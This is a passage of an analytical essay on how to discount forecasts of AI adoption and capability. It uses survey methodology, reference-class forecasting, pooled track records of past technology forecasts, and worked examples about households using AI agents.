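The period a survey covers affects its results too. If a person uses AI on one random day each month, a survey about the past month will always count them, but one about the past week will count them only about a quarter of the time. The wording also matters, because "AI", unlike "generative AI", can include the software that has filtered spam for decades. Anyone measuring growth should therefore compare editions of the same survey and check that the question hasn't changed.

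People are also unreliable judges of what AI does for them. In an early trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, as Dubach recounts. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users how much time they save.

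### Is AI spreading faster than the computer did?

GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant of its kind, went on sale in June 2022. About three years later, 90 per cent of developers were using AI. By contrast, the household products that Golder and Tellis studied took an average of six years to reach 1.7 per cent of homes. But programmers are unusually easy to win over, since they work at computers all day and like trying new software.

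For the general public, the fairest place to start each clock is the first product that ordinary people bought or used in large numbers:

| Technology | Clock starts | Time elapsed | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 years | About 8% of households owned one |
| Internet | Opening to general commercial use, 1995 | 2 years | About 18% of households had access |
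| Smartphone | iPhone, 2007 | 4 years | About 35% of adults owned one |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Under 2 years | Nearly 40% of adults under 65 used it |

The last figure is from an August 2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming and is now well out of date, but AI was already ahead of the others. Counting from earlier, more specialised products doesn't change the order. Hobbyists could buy a computer kit in 1975, nine years before the 8 per cent figure, and programmers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020, four years before the 40 per cent figure.

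The comparison still favors AI, because the first three rows count people who had paid for something. The first IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars, and even a family that bought a cheaper home computer had to find a use for it. Anyone with a phone or a laptop could open ChatGPT for free, and a person who did so a few times counts as a user. AI spread quickly partly because the three older technologies were already widespread.

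Some people underestimated AI uptake. In his Council on Foreign Relations talk, Amodei recalled that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years the models would earn billions of dollars and help people program. Others objected that this couldn't happen, and it did. He didn't name the objectors or give any rival figures, so nobody can calculate how much they underestimated it. He was also recalling one of his own successes.

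## How far should current claims about the spread of AI be discounted?

Generative AI initially spread faster than the personal computer or the smartphone, but that doesn't show how far to trust the next forecast. The track record of similar forecasts is a better guide. Deciding which forecasts are similar is difficult, because the discount changes by years depending on whether AI spreads more like headsets or more like free software.

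### Reference-class forecasting

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, finds the distribution of their outcomes and places the new case within it. The forecaster adjusts for what makes the new case different only after doing this. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979 as a remedy for the planning fallacy. Psychologists call it the "outside view", as opposed to the "inside view" of working through the details of one plan.

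Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's own example. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken. About 40 per cent had given up, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, 3.2 to 5.3 times as long as it had estimated. The expert had already known about the other teams when writing down an estimate, but hadn't used that knowledge.

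The size of the correction depends on the class of forecast. Flyvbjerg reports that passenger numbers on new railways were on average 51.4 per cent below forecast, an overshoot ratio of about 2. Traffic on new roads differed from the forecast by only 9.5 per cent on average. A planner who knew this would roughly halve a railway forecast and barely change a road forecast.

### Does the outside view help?

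Most of the evidence on reference class forecasting comes from construction costs. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually beat conventional estimates. In one comparison, it did better only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Icelandic road planners had little to gain from it because their forecasts were already good. Some researchers doubt that bias causes most cost overruns and blame complexity and honest error instead.

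Discounting can also lead to mistakes. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, it would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones. Applying a standard discount to mobile phones in 1981 would have been the same kind of mistake.

Some evidence also comes from forecasts of world events. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to score more than 55,000 written explanations from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters whose explanations relied on the inside view tended to be less accurate. Scores from an older program that detects comparisons with similar cases correlated with a forecaster's accuracy at 0.28. But only 19 per cent of explanations contained any statistical reasoning, while 77 per cent contained reasoning about causes.

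Those correlations could arise because good forecasters like statistics. But the tournament team also gave randomly chosen forecasters up to an hour of training on comparison classes and other topics, and they scored 6 to 12 per cent better than the untrained group in each of the four years.

Flyvbjerg concedes that forecasting from similar past cases (the "outside view") has two weaknesses that matter for AI. Similar cases are hard to find for an unfamiliar technology, and the forecast can miss an outcome more extreme than any precedent.

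### Pooling the old forecasts

The table pools the main forecasts scored so far. Unfulfilled claims count as lower bounds, as of December 2026.

| What people forecast | Number of forecasts | Overshoot ratio (geometric mean) | Range of ratios | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset shipments, four to five years ahead (IDC) | 8 | 10 | 7.3 to 19 | At least 1.4 to at least 2.5 |
| Numbers of self-driving cars or rides | 4 | Too scattered to average | Under 0.6 to about 600 | – |
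| Dates for self-driving cars | 8 | – | – | 1.1 to at least 5.5 |
| Shipments of all wearables | 9 | 0.9 | 0.37 to 2.7 | 1.5 for ABI Research's 485 million |
| Smartwatch shipments | 6 | 1.2 | 0.48 to 2.5 | – |
| Connected devices in 2020 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.4 | About 2 for 50 billion, if reached around 2030 |
| Mobile phone subscribers | 5 | 0.1 | 0.008 to 0.9 | About 0.35 for AT&T's 900,000 |
| AI's share of Anthropic's code | 1 | 1.8 | – | 2.3 to 3.1 |

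The five averages for consumer products range from 0.1 to 10, so their geometric mean, about 1.1, is a nearly useless guide to how far new forecasts should be discounted. Dividing every forecast by 1.1 would still leave those for headsets and mobile phones wrong by a factor of ten.

The pool of forecasts also isn't a random sample, since it includes famous failures and famous underestimates, and IDC's eight headset forecasts aren't independent. The delay factors are a little more useful if each product counts only once, however many forecasts people made about it.

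### Half of all households in three years

Suppose the head of an AI company says in December 2026 that within three years, half of American households will use an AI agent every week. This claim can be scored because it has a threshold and a deadline.

Six rows of the table have a delay factor. Using the middle value where there are several, the factors are about 0.35 for mobile phones, 1.5 for wearables, 2 for connected devices, 2.7 for Anthropic's code, and at least 2 for headsets and for self-driving cars. The last two have no upper limit, but the median of the six would still be between 2 and 2.4. Multiplying the claim's three years by that range moves its date from the end of 2029 to between the end of 2032 and early 2034.

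The range around that is wide. With the delay factor for wearables, half of households would be using an agent by mid-2031. With the factor for mobile phones, they would reach that point around the end of 2027, two years early. Two of the six cases are still unfulfilled, so a forecaster who relied on this pool alone should allow up to a one-in-three chance that half of households never use an agent.

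### Headsets, smartphones or free software?

The next step is to choose a narrower class. Cantarelli and colleagues explain that a broad class has many cases but mixes unlike things, and that narrowing it makes it more relevant but may leave too few cases to be reliable. Each of the three classes here contains only one product, so they show only how much the choice of class matters.

The smartphone and chatbot figures are for adults, so they need converting to households. If half of all households contain two adults, the other half contain one, and partners decide independently, half of households will have a weekly user once about 38 per cent of adults are weekly users. If partners always make the same choice, the share of adults needed is 50 per cent.

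Agents that ordinary people could use arrived around the middle of 2025. Smartphones reached 35 per cent of American adults four years after the first iPhone. If agents spread at the same pace from mid-2025, they would reach that level in mid-2029 and pass the household threshold between late 2029 and 2031.

Free chatbots had a faster start. Nearly 40 per cent of adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, or about 20 percentage points a year. But that counts people who had tried it, and the claim is about weekly use. The outcome therefore depends on how many people keep going:

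| If agents spread like | Half of households use one weekly |
|---|---|
| Headsets | After mid-2034, if ever |
| Smartphones | Late 2029 to 2031 |
| Free chatbots, and two-thirds of those who try an agent use it weekly | Spring 2028 to spring 2029 |
| Free chatbots, and one-third of those who try an agent use it weekly | Never |

In the last row, even if every adult in the country tried an agent, at most 44 per cent of households would have a weekly user. A third is about the share of Quest headsets that remained in use.

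To combine the classes, a forecaster has to weight them. Suppose the chance of meeting the deadline is near zero if agents resemble headsets, 40 per cent if they resemble smartphones and 60 per cent if they resemble free software. Weights of one-fifth, two-fifths and two-fifths give

0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 40 per cent.

The most likely dates would then run from 2028 to 2031, with a median near the end of 2030 and perhaps a one-in-five chance of the mid-2030s or never. That is a delay factor of about 1.3, much lower than the factor from the wider pool. Giving headsets three-fifths of the weight would put the chance of meeting the deadline at only 20 per cent. These numbers are judgements, and disagreements about the spread of AI are often about the weights.

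### Is AI like a gadget at all?

There are good reasons to give headsets little weight. AI runs on devices people already own, is often free, and improves without a new purchase. Someone who bought a VR headset in 2016 had to buy another to get better lenses, whereas a company can give every chatbot user a better model overnight.

OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone was using the company's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. GPT-5 chose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The episode supports both sides, because people ignored a better tool that was a click away but started using it after one change to the product.

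Agents may not stay free for long, since one that works for hours costs far more to run than a chatbot answering a question. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that by the end of August 2026 the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers were using over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day. No household will spend that much, but an agent that books a train ticket costs only a tiny fraction of it.

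The better argument for a large discount is that organisations adopt AI more slowly than individuals do. A person can start using a chatbot immediately, but a hospital that wants AI to read scans has to change its procedures, decide who checks the results, settle who is liable for mistakes and win its doctors' trust. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares this with American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which it presumably wouldn't do if firms readily adopted them without help.

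So the household claim deserves a smaller discount than a claim that half of all companies will rely on agents by the same date.

### Why missed sales don't cast doubt on abilities

An adoption forecast can fail even when the product works. The first Oculus Rift did what its makers said it would, and most people still didn't want one.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an untested gadget works. If it works, it has a 30 per cent chance of selling as well as forecast, and if it doesn't, it has none. The gadget then misses its sales forecast. The chance that it works is now

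(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 74 per cent,

only slightly lower than before. If people had already seen it work, the starting figure would be 100 per cent and poor sales wouldn't change it at all. In the same way, a proof that AI has found is correct or incorrect whatever happened to smart fridges.

The failure of Elon Musk's promise of complete autonomy is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of abilities that nobody has demonstrated, but forecasters have lately underestimated AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026, in 88 hours, as Patel recounts.

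A forecaster can predict a technology's abilities well and its effects on society badly. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of what 2026 would look like. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but says those about society were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The guide disagrees with Kokotajlo about AI's future, so its praise is more persuasive than its criticism.

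### The case for slow diffusion

*Lab vs. Life* quotes the best-known forecast by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". The forecast is about how AI is used and what effects that has, so they say neither a new breakthrough nor a disappointing model should count as evidence for or against it.

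*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product for simple tasks, and finally people and institutions reorganise around it. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model speeds up only some of the stages. For example, human review delays the release of AI-written code.

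The blogger Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, wrote a long reply that disagrees mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the obstacles to using AI lie outside its design, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. They also said that researchers were "nowhere close" to self-improvement, which now looks less plausible. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

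Their argument about use can hold despite that mistake. A more direct objection is that a capable enough AI could do much of the adapting itself, for instance by checking other programs' work or rewriting a company's procedures. That would help firms that want to change do so faster, but it wouldn't get a liability law passed or persuade a reluctant hospital to adopt it.

A bigger weakness is that the forecast is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor say the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They give no threshold for "transformative", so they could claim success in almost any world short of a sudden upheaval. They do admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Averaging their dates with those of *AI 2027* would therefore be a mistake, because neither side's reasoning supports a date in between.

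### What the forecasts of 2026 are about

Several recent forecasts seem to contradict one another partly because they concern different things:

| Who | When | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical job, median 2050 if it happens this century | Ability, price and being on sale |
| The same panel | April–May 2026 | 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches electricity's | Effects |
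| Dwarkesh Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Ability |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | About a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Ability |
| Ege Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | Unclear |

Earlier in the year, the podcaster Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position after watching AI's progress in mathematics. The new forecast doesn't cover how many people will use AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity.

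Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research will speed itself up as much as Patel expects. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives 2040 as Erdil's date for full automation but doesn't define the term. If full automation means that machines *could* do all work, the date is a forecast of ability. It is a much bolder forecast if machines must actually *do* all work by then, because employers and governments would also have to accept it.

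The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasts concern an AI system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The system must be commercially available, but the forecasts don't require anyone to buy it. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Combining the panel's medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

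The panel also expects large effects fairly soon. On average, its experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and another 35 per cent chance that it will be more important. AI could transform the economy long before it beats professionals at every kind of office work.

The panel was probably too cautious about near-term abilities. In spring 2026 its experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

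### From late cars to late AI

Sceptics often compare AI agents with self-driving cars. Like the cars of 2016, agents do well in demonstrations but fail in rare situations, so it may also take a decade before they can work without supervision.

Part of this argument is sound. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a hundred-step task correctly only 37 per cent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. Human help also costs money, and Brooks argues in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the rate of human intervention will determine whether robotaxis are profitable. The same must be true of many agents. Brooks also expects companies to keep language models "boxed in" with mechanisms, most of which nobody has invented yet.

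But most office work, unlike driving, doesn't have to be right the first time. Suppose an AI agent drafts reports that would each take a person an hour, and four out of five are usable. If the person spends ten minutes checking each draft and rewrites the failures from scratch, the agent still saves an average of 38 minutes per report. A driverless car with the same success rate would be worthless. AI companies also don't need a permit and a depot in every city. The comparison with driverless cars therefore fits agents that move money or prescribe drugs without supervision much better than it fits agents whose work somebody can check or undo.

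A correct forecast about cars is weak evidence of good judgement about AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) cite one as a credential. In 2016 Allyn-Feuer predicted that level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, because of the "long tail of unusual situations". The forecast was right that carmakers would not deliver what they had promised, but Waymo had opened a small driverless service in Phoenix by then.

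They estimate a 0.4 per cent chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and companies will have deployed it at scale. To get this figure, they multiply the probabilities of ten steps, including cheap robots, enough chips and no derailment by war. The steps average 58 per cent, and 0.58 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.004. If they had averaged 80 per cent, the answer would have been 11 per cent, more than 25 times higher. Small differences in judgement about each step therefore affect the estimate far more than anything that happened to cars. The estimate also combines ability with deployment, so it is of little use for predicting how soon AI will be able to do any particular job.

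### A separate discount for each kind of claim

A sensible discount depends on the claim. The multipliers below apply to the time a forecast allows. They are rough judgements based on few cases.

| Kind of claim | Multiply the time by | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already do something | No discount | Anyone can check the demonstration |
| AI will be able to do something new | No fixed number, but a wide range both ways | Musk was far too early, and the expert panel was too late |
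| A product will be on sale | 1 to 1.6 if the ability exists, at least 2 if it doesn't | Toyota, Honda and Google were slightly late, but those who needed a car without a driver everywhere were very late |
| People will have tried it | About 1 if it is free | Chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies |
| People will rely on it | About 1.3 at home, 2 to 3 in organisations | The household example, and Anthropic's own code |
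| It will change output or jobs | At least 3 | Every earlier stage has to come first |

The last row has the least evidence behind it, because few forecasts of AI's economic effects have come due. The predicted size of the effect should be discounted as well as the predicted date. In the GitHub study of coding tools, the percentage rise in releases was a sixth of the rise in commits, so a forecast that assumed releases would rise as fast as commits would have overstated their rise sixfold.

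The discount also depends on who makes the claim. These multipliers suit claims by company heads and by firms that sell growth forecasts. A factor of 2 would move the expert panel's median from 2050 to 2074, even though the panel has no product to sell and has recently erred by expecting AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did.
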